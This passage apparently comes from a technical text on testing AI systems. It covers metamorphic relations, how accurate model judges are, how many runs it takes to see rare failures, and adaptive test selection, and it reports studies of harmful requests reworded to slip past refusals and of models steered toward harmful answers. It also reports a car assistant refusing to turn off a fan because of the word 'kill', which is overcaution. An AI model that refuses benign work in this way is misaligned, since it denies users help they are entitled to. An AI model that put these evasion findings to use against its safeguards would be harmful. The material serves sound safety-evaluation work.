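Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test commercial tools that rate text as positive or negative. Changing a place name in tweets addressed to airlines changed the rating from Google's tool in 20.8% of cases. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made that tool's rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's tool. In a trial, practitioners who had CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

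In 2023, Garn, Kampel and Leithner combined an invariance relation with covering arrays. They treated the words of a yes-or-no question as factors and their synonyms as levels. A question with four replaceable words and three versions of each has 81 wordings, and nine of them are enough to cover every pair of word choices. Since synonyms should not change the answer, the recorded answer to the original question can be used to check all the others.

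Perko and colleagues tested T5 and LLaMA, two early language models, and report that accuracy on the reworded questions was roughly the same as on the originals. This doesn't show that the answers were stable. If rewording turned 10% of answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same even though a fifth of the answers had changed. In the later *KomMKonLLM* project, Leithner, Kampel and Garn (2025) set out to measure the consistency of answers.

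Cho and colleagues ran a much larger study. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using tasks such as answering questions and rating the sentiment of a text. Violation rates ranged from almost zero to 80%. The relation with the highest rate was that swapping the two sides of an unequal relationship, such as parent and child, should produce the opposite answer.

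Moshood and colleagues applied seven transformations to 97 harmful requests, giving 1,836 follow-ups. Three model judges voted on whether each response was a refusal. The table counts only follow-ups to requests that the model had originally refused:

| | Cho and colleagues | Moshood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 36 | 7 |
| Tests | 561,267 | 3,417 |
| Apparent violations | 18% | 9.1% |
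| Violations that people reviewed | 967 | 312 |
| Share confirmed | 62% | 6.1% |

The shares confirmed differ by a factor of ten because real failures were much rarer in the safety study, at 0.6% of tests compared with roughly 11% in the larger study. False alarms were about equally common, at about 7% of all tests in the larger study, if the reviewed sample is typical, and just under 9% in the safety study. The real failure rate in the safety study could be somewhat higher than 0.6%, because nobody reviewed the responses that the judges had labelled as refusals.

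Even so, the 19 confirmed violations contradicted six of the nine system-card claims that the requests could test in this way, although both models had refused over 95% of the original requests.

### When a relation gives the wrong verdict

The most common cause of false alarms in the larger study was a transformation that did not do what the relation required. For instance, a routine for adding misspellings turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Substituting a synonym can also change the right answer, though more subtly. Replacing "tallest building" with "highest building" keeps the meaning, but replacing "great" with "superb" can make a film review more positive.

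In safety tests, a faulty transformation can make a harmful request harmless, so that helping becomes the right response. Moshood and colleagues reviewed 312 violations and found that in 159 of them the follow-up request had lost the harmful intent of the source. Yet 89.3% of the 150 follow-ups they examined from the whole set had kept it. Faulty transformations are overrepresented among the apparent failures because a model is more likely to help with a harmless request. Checking a general sample of follow-ups therefore overstates how often the ones behind apparent failures keep the harmful intent.

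The team's method of selecting tests probably made this worse. Its program could transform a request several times, and the team prioritized the follow-ups with the most transformations. Several small changes can together alter the meaning of a request, even if each one seems harmless.

Repeating a test doesn't solve this problem, because a model that correctly answers a changed question will tend to keep doing so. Cho and colleagues ran every violating pair ten times in all. Among the violations that people had reviewed, 46% of those caused by faulty transformations recurred every time, compared with 21% of the real ones.

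A system can also satisfy a relation by being consistently wrong. In about 27% of the tests in the larger study, the relation held even though the answer to the source input was wrong. An agent that helps with every harmful request satisfies every invariance relation, and so does one that refuses everything. Moshood and colleagues avoided this problem by using only requests that the model should have refused and did. More generally, a suite based on relations needs some source tests whose correct outcome is known.

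Relations can also conflict. Under one relation in Cho and colleagues' catalogue, reversing the case of every letter leaves a text's sentiment unchanged. Under another, capitalising nouns and adjectives strengthens it. Reversing the case of a review written entirely in lower case puts it all in capitals, so a system that treats capitals as emphasis will satisfy the second relation and break the first.

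In safety testing, the conflict is often about policy. Suppose a user asks about lethal doses of a medicine and adds that she is a nurse. One tester may require the same response as if she hadn't mentioned her job, because the AI cannot verify it. Another may expect more help because her job gives the request a plausible medical purpose. The developer has to settle which rule applies before either tester can count a response as a failure.

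A confirmed violation still doesn't show developers what to repair. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where a failed test leads developers to a particular place in the code. The cause of a language model's failure may lie in its billions of parameters.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

A model judge can miss real failures and flag acceptable behaviour. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable cases that it flags. Suppose an agent fails in 0.5% of 10,000 tests, and a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

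| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Acceptable cases | 99.5 | 9,850.5 | 9,950 |
| Total | 144.5 | 9,855.5 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 144.5 flagged cases (31%) are real failures. The failure rate calculated from the judge's verdicts would be 1.4%, almost three times the true rate of 0.5%. A judge that passed every case would be right 99.5% of the time, so this judge's 99% accuracy is not a reason to trust it.

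The share of flagged cases that are real failures depends heavily on how often the agent fails. With the same judge, that share would be 8% if the agent failed in 0.1% of tests and 96% if it failed in 20%. A judge that works well on a weak model can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a better one.

False alarms also accumulate over a suite. With a 1% false-alarm rate per row, an agent that never fails has only a 53% chance of passing all 64 rows of the pairwise array, and less than a 1% chance of passing all 512 rows of the array for triples. A tester who requires a clean pass needs people to check the flagged cases before reporting a failure.

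If the tester knows the judge's error rates, they can correct the overall failure rate. With q as the share of tests flagged, s as the sensitivity and a as the false-alarm rate, the true rate is

(q − a) / (s − a).

Here the correction gives (0.01445 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.5%. But it is fragile when failures are rare. If the judge's real false-alarm rate were 1.2% and the tester assumed 1%, the corrected figure would be 0.72% instead of 0.5%.

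### How accurate safety judges are

Judges can do well when they have a definite reference to compare a response with. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 judged responses using a summary of the expected unsafe answer to each question. On 100 examples, it agreed with one human reviewer in 95% of cases and with another in 96%, while the two reviewers agreed with each other in 97%. It is worth writing such a summary for each configuration where possible.

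Without a reference answer, results are much more mixed. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three open-weight judges were unanimous on only about 22% of some 280,000 responses. If there were only two possible labels, three judges choosing at random would be unanimous 25% of the time. A majority vote among judges that disagree this much is weak evidence.

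*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to attempts to draw harmful content from language models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, partly because the sample contained only responses that another judge had already flagged. People considered 5,205 of them harmless. The sample left out the plain refusals that most judges handle easily, so the accuracy figures apply to the cases a tester most needs to get right rather than to a whole test suite.

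Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge wrongly flagged 43 of 500 responses and missed three failures. All 43 were refusals followed by harmless related material, such as advice on prevention. *UDHRBench* (2026), which concerns human rights, found that three of its judges, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while another judge did the reverse.

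For tests of combinations, the worst errors are those that depend on the factors. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares agents' responses with and without stored memory. A human reviewer checked 855 pairs of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had judged. These are the shares of responses that each considered unsafe:

| | Model judge | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 13.3% | 9.7% |
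| With memory | 33.6% | 20.7% |

Memory raises the rate of unsafe behaviour by 20 percentage points according to the judge's verdicts, but by only 11 according to the reviewer's. Most of this gap arises because the judge wrongly flagged 16.5% of acceptable responses with memory, compared with 4.5% without it. If the judge's false alarms rose only when memory and some other factor were both present, a tester could mistake them for a dangerous interaction between the two factors.

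### Auditing both verdicts

A tester should have people review a sample of the cases that the judge flagged and a sample of those it passed. Reviewing the flagged cases shows how many are real failures. In the example with 10,000 tests, reviewing all 145 or so flagged cases is feasible and removes the false alarms. Most audits review only flagged cases because passed cases are so numerous, but a tester who reviews none of the passed cases cannot know what failures the judge misses.

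A small random sample of passed cases gives little reassurance when failures are rare. With five failures among some 9,855 passes, a sample of 200 has only a 10% chance of including at least one. Finding none in 200 would also be unsurprising if 1.5% of the passes were failures, which would mean about 148 missed failures, more than three times the number the judge caught.

To measure sensitivity, the tester can collect transcripts of known failures and mix them in with the others without telling the judge. These failures should resemble the ones the tester is worried about, since a judge that catches explicit threats may miss bad financial advice. Estimating the false-alarm rate takes more work, because people would have to review about 9,900 acceptable cases to measure a rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

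An audit with equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses can estimate both error rates efficiently, but the share of flagged responses that are actually unsafe will not be the same in deployment. In the SARSteer sample, 37% of all responses and 81% of flagged responses were unsafe. If only 0.5% of all responses were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the share of flagged responses that were unsafe would fall to 3.5%.

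The audit should also check the judge's reliability at each level of each factor, because an average can hide a judge that is reliable on cases without memory but unreliable on cases with it. If a failure seems to depend on a combination of factors, the tester should have people review cases with the full combination and cases with one factor changed, without telling them which are which.

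## How often to repeat each test

An agent that fails in 5% of runs of a configuration will pass a single run 95% of the time. *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) points out that the standard definition of a covering array does not account for this. The tester therefore also has to decide how many times to run each configuration.

### How many runs it takes to see a failure

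If a configuration fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p).

For p = 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the tester needs 59 runs. When p is small, the answer is close to 3/p. The last two columns show the cost of giving every row of the arrays for the UK institute's twelve factors that many runs:

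| Failure rate | Runs per configuration | 64-row array | 512-row array |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 320 | 2,560 |
| 10% | 29 | 1,856 | 14,848 |
| 5% | 59 | 3,776 | 30,208 |
| 1% | 299 | 19,136 | 153,088 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 191,680 | 1,533,440 |

The institute's average of about 2,500 runs for each model and environment is too few to run even the smaller array 59 times. A configuration that fails in 1% of runs still has a 55% chance of passing all 59. If the judge misses one failure in ten, each configuration needs 66 runs instead of 59.

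### Failures that a few runs miss

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single run can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the models into answering. They first recorded one answer in which the model always chose its most likely next word or word fragment, then drew 10,000 answers at random for each request. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer:

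| Model | Single answer | At least one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many answers, even rare judging errors matter. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never did anything wrong. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made such errors less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

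Few testers can afford 10,000 runs. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared five runs with 150. They used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and drew the 150 answers separately from the first five:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
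| Unsafe answers, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed within 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Five runs per prompt gave 28,470 answers for each model, which was enough to measure the overall rate of unsafe answers. Five runs were too few, however, to identify the prompts that can fail. A prompt with a 2% failure rate has a 90% chance of passing five runs and a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150. The study also missed some prompts that can fail, since a prompt with a 0.1% failure rate has an 86% chance of passing all 150 runs.

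Some of the 790 may be false alarms, because a single wrong label among 150 is enough for a safe prompt to be counted as a hidden failure. One of the researchers rated 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. About 19% of the answers the judge had called failures were acceptable.

### Choosing which prompts to repeat

Broadwater and Broadwater also tried to predict which prompts would fail later after passing five runs. They described each prompt by 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and 35 simple text features, such as length, readability and negation. They trained a series of decision trees on these descriptions to predict failures from the first five runs. To keep the test fair, they scored each prompt with trees trained on prompts with a different intent. They used the scores to rank the prompts that had not yet failed and looked at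 the top 10%.

For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts in the top 10% had a hidden failure. These were 25.4% of all its hidden failures, about 2.5 times as many as a random choice would find. For Gemma, the top 10% contained 18.7% of its hidden failures. A simpler ranking, by similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, did almost as well, finding 2.4 times as many as a random choice for Qwen and 1.7 times for Gemma. Ranking by length helped for Gemma but was worse than chance for Qwen.

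A tester with a limited budget can use such a ranking to decide which prompts to run more times, but low-ranked prompts can still fail. Three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top 10%. The researchers also tested the ranking on the 313 requests that Angell and colleagues had used, with 25 runs each, but found too few hidden failures to judge it. Among prompts that had passed five runs, two of 309 failed later with a basic safety instruction in the system prompt, compared with 21 of 277 without it.

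### What each kind of repeat measures

Two runs of the same configuration can differ for several reasons, and a tester has to repeat different things to detect each one:

| What varies | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model's random choice of words | The same rendering, with the deployed settings |
| The wording, files and tools | The configuration, with a new rendering each time |
| Random details of the simulated environment | The configuration, with a new random seed each time |
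| The system that runs the model | The same tests on different days, noting the model version |

A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses words. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely continuation. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran each prompt in a safety set 100 times on Gemma 3n E4B at three temperatures. The failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 therefore removed only about a quarter of the failures.

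The effect of temperature may also differ between models. A fuller version of the study, Broadwater's *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), compares four models at temperatures from 0 to 0.8. The failure rate hardly changed for three models and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS 20B. Most of that model's failures at temperature 0 were garbled text, so the fall may reflect fewer garbled answers rather than fewer harmful ones. The choice of prompts mattered more than temperature. At temperature 0, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time on this second set of prompts, compared with 5.5% on the first.

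Broadwater found that estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That is enough to estimate an average over many prompts, but not the failure rate of a single prompt. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, an estimate from 50 runs has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and there is an 8% chance that none of the runs fails.

Repeating one rendering of a configuration does not measure how often the others fail. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to break the model, could change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. Suppose one wording in ten makes an agent fail half the time and the other nine never do, so the configuration's average failure rate is 5%. A tester who picks one wording and runs it 59 times has a 10% chance of seeing a failure. If the tester uses a new wording in each of the 59 runs, the chance is 95%.

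The same applies to random details of the simulated environment, such as the selection of transcripts in the UK study. A tester who fixes that selection and repeats the run will get many results for one set of transcripts.

The system that runs the model can change too. Broadwater warns that temporary problems on the provider's servers can make runs resemble one another, so error estimates that assume independent runs are too optimistic. If a server problem affects one day in 20, 59 runs on a single day have only a 5% chance of encountering it. Broadwater and Broadwater did not record the exact model revision or hardware, so a change between their two samples could have created or hidden some failures, though the nearly identical overall rates make a large change unlikely.

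### More repeats or more rows

A tester with 512 runs for the UK institute's twelve factors could run the 64-row pairwise array eight times or the 512-row array for triples once. Both plans test each pair of levels from two eight-level factors eight times. The 512-row array also covers every triple of levels, while the repeated array covers only 64 of the 512 triples from the three eight-level factors.

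If a failure depends on one of those pairs and occurs at the same rate whatever the other factors are, the two plans are equally likely to find it. If it depends on one particular triple of eight-level factors, the larger array does better. This table gives the chance of seeing the failure at least once:

| Failure rate when the triple is present | 64 rows, eight runs each | 512 rows, one run each |
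|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 30% | 11.8% | 30% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 5% |

New rows also combine each pair with different levels of the other factors. In the repeated array, all eight runs of a pair from two eight-level factors come from the same row, so they will all pass if another level in that row prevents the failure that the pair would otherwise cause.

The same reasoning applies to larger budgets. Repeating the 64-row array 59 times gives each pair 59 runs and takes 3,776 runs in total. The 4,096-row array for four-way combinations takes only 320 more, tests each pair of eight-level factors 64 times, and includes every triple and every combination of four.

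An array's *index*, written λ, is the smallest number of times that any combination appears in it. Calbert and Dougherty (2022), in *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index*, proved that when t and v are fixed, the number of rows needed grows in proportion to log k + λ, whereas repeating an array λ times multiplies its size by λ. For six-way combinations of 2,000 factors with seven levels each, their upper bound is about 5.96 million rows for λ = 1 and 9.07 million for λ = 10, an increase of only about 52%. The increase is small because, by the time a random array contains the last few combinations, it already contains most of the others many times. The UK example has no such saving, because its 64 rows already contain every combination of levels for each pair of eight-level factors exactly once.

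Repeats are still necessary when the tester wants to know about one particular configuration, such as the one most customers will use. They are also needed after a failure. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) warns that a combination found in only a few rows may give a different result when the tester runs them again. If a row fails in 12 of 20 new runs, and in none of 20 after the tester changes one factor, that factor almost certainly matters, which one run of each version could not have shown. Repeats can also be the better choice when building a new environment costs much more than running an old one again.

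### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

A failure that testers are unlikely to see can still be common in use. If a model answers a million requests a day and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the model will give one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

Angell and colleagues estimate such small probabilities by *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that pushes it towards harmful answers. They then draw k answers from the unsafe version and calculate

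(1/k) Σ hᵢ · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Here hᵢ is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give that answer. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the unsafe version was 2,000 times more likely than the original to give each of them. The original's estimated failure rate is then (100/500)/2,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 runs of the original would produce no failures 95% of the time.

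The estimate is correct on average only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. To ensure this, the researchers blend the two versions or switch back to the original partway through an answer. With 1,000 answers per request, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary runs. This comparison is weak for the rarest failures, because 10,000 runs will miss a one-in-10,000 failure 37% of the time. The method requires access to the model's internal activity.

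A different problem is to predict the worst request among many that nobody has tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the failure probability of each request in a small sample and study how the highest values grow with the size of the sample. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one request in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n,

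−log Q(n) = A · n⁻ᶜ,

and estimate A and c from the ten requests with the highest failure probabilities. Suppose, for example, that one request in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The logarithm has halved, so the formula predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase. One request in 10,000 should then exceed 10%, and one in 100,000 should exceed 32%.

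Jones and colleagues tested these forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In most of these tests, a failure meant that the model produced one specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could calculate directly. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

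The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as those in deployment. The rows of a covering array don't meet this assumption, because the array's design determines how often rare combinations appear. A tester who wants a forecast for deployment needs a separate random sample of real use, and the forecast will fail if users later change what they ask. Ten requests are also few to extrapolate from, so a different sample can give a quite different answer.

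### Failures and patterns that arise by chance

When a tester tries many configurations, some will look dangerous by chance. If an agent fails in 1% of runs regardless of the configuration, running each row of the 512-row array once will produce about five failures. The failing rows will probably share some levels, and a tester who searches the 1,251 pairs for a pattern may well find one.

Even if the tester repeats each row a few times, some rows will seem unusually prone to failure by chance. Suppose every row has a true failure rate of 5% and the tester runs each one eight times. About three of the 512 rows will fail at least three times, an observed failure rate of about 38% or more. To keep the chance of any false finding below 5%, the tester would have to ignore every row with fewer than five failures, and would then miss many real differences. Instead, the tester should run the suspicious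 rows again and judge them only by the new results, so that the same data isn't used both to select the rows and to evaluate them.

A factor with more levels is more likely to show a significant difference by chance. In the UK study, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each of the 253 pairs of AI model and environment. For each factor, they counted how many fits showed a significant difference between at least two levels. Oversight has two levels, which allows one comparison, while the date has eight, which allows 28. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false finding and all were independent, a date with no effect would still appear significant in 76% of fits. The comparisons overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it is well above the 5% for oversight. The researchers note that they did not correct for this, so their counts can't show whether the date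 matters more often than oversight.

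## Choosing the next test from earlier results

*Adaptive selection* uses earlier results to choose each new test, as a tester does when rerunning a suspicious row. A covering array fixes every test in advance, so a failure in row 3 has no effect on row 40. After that failure, an adaptive tester would use more of the remaining runs on configurations that resemble row 3.

### The adaptive loop

The usual procedure has six steps:

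1. Run an initial set of tests that includes every level of every factor, such as a pairwise array.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the failure rate from the factors.
3. Use the model to score configurations that nobody has run.
4. Run the configurations with the highest scores.
5. Add the new results to the data and go back to step 2.
6. Stop when the budget runs out, when even the highest score is acceptably low, or when several rounds have found nothing new.

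The 64-row array for the UK institute's twelve factors contains enough configurations to fit the additive logistic model, though each row needs several runs. Scoring all 7,372,800 configurations then takes little compute, because each prediction is a sum of 13 numbers. A tester who has full results from earlier models can instead start with a test order learned from those results.

One common scoring rule is

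score(x) = ℓ(x) + κ · s(x),

where ℓ(x) is the predicted log-odds that configuration x fails and s(x) is the standard error of that prediction. The tester chooses κ. At zero, the rule picks the configuration with the highest predicted failure rate. A larger κ favours configurations about which the tester knows little.

Suppose a tester varies an instruction in the prompt and whether a human reviews the agent's actions, and has these invented results:

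| Instruction | Human review | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | 40 | 4 |
| none | no | 40 | 10 |
| "act independently" | yes | 40 | 10 |
| "meet the deadline" | yes | 10 | 2 |

Removing review triples the odds of failure, from 1:9 to 1:3. The additive model therefore predicts odds of 1:1 (50%) for "act independently" without review and 3:4 (43%) for "meet the deadline" without review. The standard errors are 0.74 and 1.02. The second is larger because the tester has run the deadline instruction only ten times.

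With κ = 0, the scores are 0 and −0.29, so the tester would run "act independently" next. With κ = 2, they are 1.48 and 1.75, so the tester would run "meet the deadline" instead. Suppose the tester runs "meet the deadline" ten times and sees eight failures. In the refitted model, removing review multiplies the odds of failure by about 4.9 instead of 3. The predicted failure rate for "act independently" without review, which nobody has run, rises from 50% to 62%, and that configuration is the next one to try.

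### Different goals need different rules

If one confirmed failure is enough to stop a release, the tester can run the tests that seem most likely to fail and stop at the first confirmed failure.

That rule works badly for developers who want a list of different failures to repair. Once the agent has failed under one combination, similar configurations also get high scores, and the tester keeps finding the same problem. For these developers, the score also needs to increase with a configuration's distance from the failures already on the list.

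A tester who wants the overall failure rate has to choose tests at random, with known probabilities. Those probabilities can favour risky configurations, but the tester must record them and correct for them afterwards.

### Estimating a rate from targeted tests

Suppose a model marks 10% of the 7,372,800 configurations as risky. The agent fails in 20% of the risky configurations and in 1% of the rest, so the true failure rate is 2.9%. The tester runs 1,000 tests and draws 80% of them from the risky group:

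| Group | Tests | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 800 | 160 | 0.125 | 20 |
| Rest | 200 | 2 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 162 | | 29 |

The raw failure rate is 16.2%, more than five times the true rate. The weights correct this. Risky configurations make up 10% of the pool but 80% of the tests, so each test of a risky configuration counts as 10/80 = 0.125 of a test. Each of the other tests counts as 90/20 = 4.5 tests. The weighted failure rate is 29/1,000 = 2.9%.

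These simple weights work because the pool is so large that removing the tested configurations hardly changes it. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for pools of any size, which remain valid when the tester changes the probabilities after every result. The estimated rate is

(1/M) Σ vₘLₘ, where vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1).

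N is the size of the pool, M is the number of tests, and m is a test's place in the sequence. Lₘ is 1 if test m fails and 0 otherwise, and qₘ is the tester's probability of choosing that configuration at that step. If the tester chooses uniformly, every weight is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary failure rate.

Every untested configuration must have some chance of selection. A tester who drew only from the risky group would get an estimate of 2.0% here, because weighting cannot account for failures that could never appear in the sample. Always running the highest-scoring configuration breaks the same condition. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing uniformly with a small probability and following the score otherwise. This removes the bias, but if the tester chooses uniformly only 10% of the time, the estimate depends almost entirely on about 100 of the 1,000 tests, and its standard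 error in this example would be about 1.7 percentage points. Turning the scores into graded selection probabilities avoids such extreme weights.

In *Active Testing* (2021), Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues used this estimator to evaluate trained models with few labelled examples. They chose each example with probability proportional to its expected loss, as predicted by a second model that they could retrain after every label. In their experiments, this method estimated the loss much more precisely than uniform sampling with the same number of labels.

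The gain may not carry over to pass/fail tests, where the expected loss is the predicted failure probability. In the example above, Kossen and colleagues' rule gives a standard error of 0.53 percentage points, the same as uniform sampling. The 80/20 split is worse, at 0.65, because each of the two failures outside the risky group adds 0.45 points to the estimate. Choosing tests in proportion to the square root of the failure probability reduces the standard error to 0.42, which uniform sampling would need about 1,600 tests to match. Kossen and colleagues' rule is ideal when the tester can predict the loss on each test, but here the model predicts only how often a group of configurations fails.

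*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds easily obtained predictions of the outcomes to the weighted estimator, so the tests mainly correct the errors in those predictions. It also gives confidence intervals that are valid for large samples.

### Evolutionary search in STELLAR

STELLAR, the BMW team's tool, keeps a population of 20 tests and breeds new ones from those that came closest to failing. It does not fit an explicit failure model.

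Sorokin and colleagues start with random configurations, have a language model write the requests, and score the system's responses. The algorithm then chooses each parent by comparing tests and keeping the better one. *Crossover* swaps levels between two parents. For example, a request for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and one for a German bar rated 5 can produce a request for an Italian bar rated 5. *Mutation* randomly changes the level of about one factor per test on average. The best tests go into the next round, and this repeats until time runs out.

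The search needs a graded score because a pass alone does not show how close the system came to failing. For harmful questions, a model judge rates each response from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Navigation responses get two scores, one for the wording of the reply and one for how well the recommended venue matches the request. A test fails if either score is below 0.75.

Not all these failures are serious. Relevance counts for 55% of the wording score, directness for 30% and offering a next step for 15%. For example, a fully relevant reply that offers a next step but gets nothing for directness scores 0.70 and fails.

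In the first study, from January 2026, Sorokin and colleagues put harmful questions to six language models and tested two navigation assistants, one of them a BMW system. They compared STELLAR with random testing and with an array covering all four-factor combinations. For harmful questions, they also compared it with ASTRAL, an existing tool that works through combinations of features. STELLAR found 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods on average, and up to 4.3 times as many. ASTRAL beat both random testing and the four-factor array on only two of the six models.

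The search did not reward finding different failures, so in September 2026 Sorokin and colleagues published a version that does. It keeps an archive of failures and rewards new tests for being unlike those in it. In each round, it also replaces some of the weakest tests with new random ones. The "greedy" variant draws several random candidates for each replacement and keeps the one least like the archive. The next section describes archives divided into a grid.

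The second study added two car-control assistants and used newer models, for a total of 18 combinations of system and model and over a million tests. Each run lasted two hours. This table averages the number of failures over the models. The percentages show how many of the groups of similar failures each method reached:

| System | STELLAR | Greedy variant | Four-way array | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
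| Harmful questions | 207 (50%) | 120 (58%) | 83 (61%) | 77 (65%) |
| Navigation, open system | 136 (75%) | 91 (86%) | 48 (85%) | 50 (82%) |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 (94%) | 147 (99%) | 122 (94%) | 125 (94%) |
| Car control, open system | 90 (47%) | 50 (50%) | 57 (28%) | 25 (54%) |

ASTRAL found an average of 82 failures on the harmful questions, about as many as the four-way array. On BMW's own car-control prototype, the greedy variant found 147 failures, the four-way array 138 and random testing 144, so guidance made little difference there.

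The paper concludes that diversified search detects failures at a rate comparable to the original search, but by its own counts, the greedy variant found 25% to 45% fewer failures in the four systems above. The greedy variant reached more kinds of failure than STELLAR in all four, but fewer than random testing on harmful questions and open car control.

Sorokin and colleagues calculated the percentages from equal-sized samples of each method's failures. This is a fair way to compare how varied the failures are, but it ignores how many each method found. STELLAR's full list of 207 failures may well include more kinds than the 77 found by random testing.

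Some of the failures would have been hard to anticipate. When a driver asked the prototype car-control assistant to turn off a light, turn off the climate control and "kill the fan", it refused to answer, probably because it treated the word "kill" as a sign of malice.

### Predicting combinations from smaller ones

*TestifAI* runs a fixed set of simple tests and predicts the results of the rest, so it goes through the loop only once. It tests classifiers, which assign labels to images or text, on inputs with several alterations at once. Each alteration has six levels of severity, including "none". Three alterations therefore have 216 configurations, of which 91 use at most two alterations and 125 use all three.

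The method runs the 91 simpler configurations on many inputs and records whether each answer is right. If the alterations act independently, the tester can multiply their success rates. For example, a system that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate alterations should be right 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. Alterations often interact, so TestifAI trains a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees, on the recorded results and uses it to predict results for the other configurations.

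To check the predictions, the researchers also ran every configuration for five tasks: recognising digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and objects in driving scenes, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They report an error below 7% for averages over groups of configurations. The forest had not been trained on any configuration with high severity in all three alterations, and for that group the error reached 10.9 percentage points in the worst task.

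Over 90% of the predictions for individual configurations were within 10 points of the true rate. This figure includes the 91 configurations used for training, which are easy to predict. If all the larger errors were among the other 125, up to 17% of the predictions for those would be off by more than 10 points.

Skipping the three-alteration tests saved 58% of the runs. Stopping each test once its estimate had settled raised the saving to between 62% and 83% in four of the five tasks. The forest's predictions were worse when the researchers trained it on the same number of configurations chosen at random.

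A random forest predicts by averaging results in its training data, so it cannot predict a failure rate higher than the highest one in that data. In the example with independent alterations, the worst pair has a success rate of 0.8 · 0.7 = 56%, so a forest trained on single alterations and pairs could not predict the 50.4% success rate for all three. Its predictions would make the system look safer than it is, and the error grows as more conditions combine.

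If an agent passes every test of one or two conditions and fails only under three, any model trained on those passes will predict another pass. The agent-update study found 18 failures like this. TestifAI recommends running a few three-alteration tests when a tester suspects such interactions, and reports that these tests improved the predictions.

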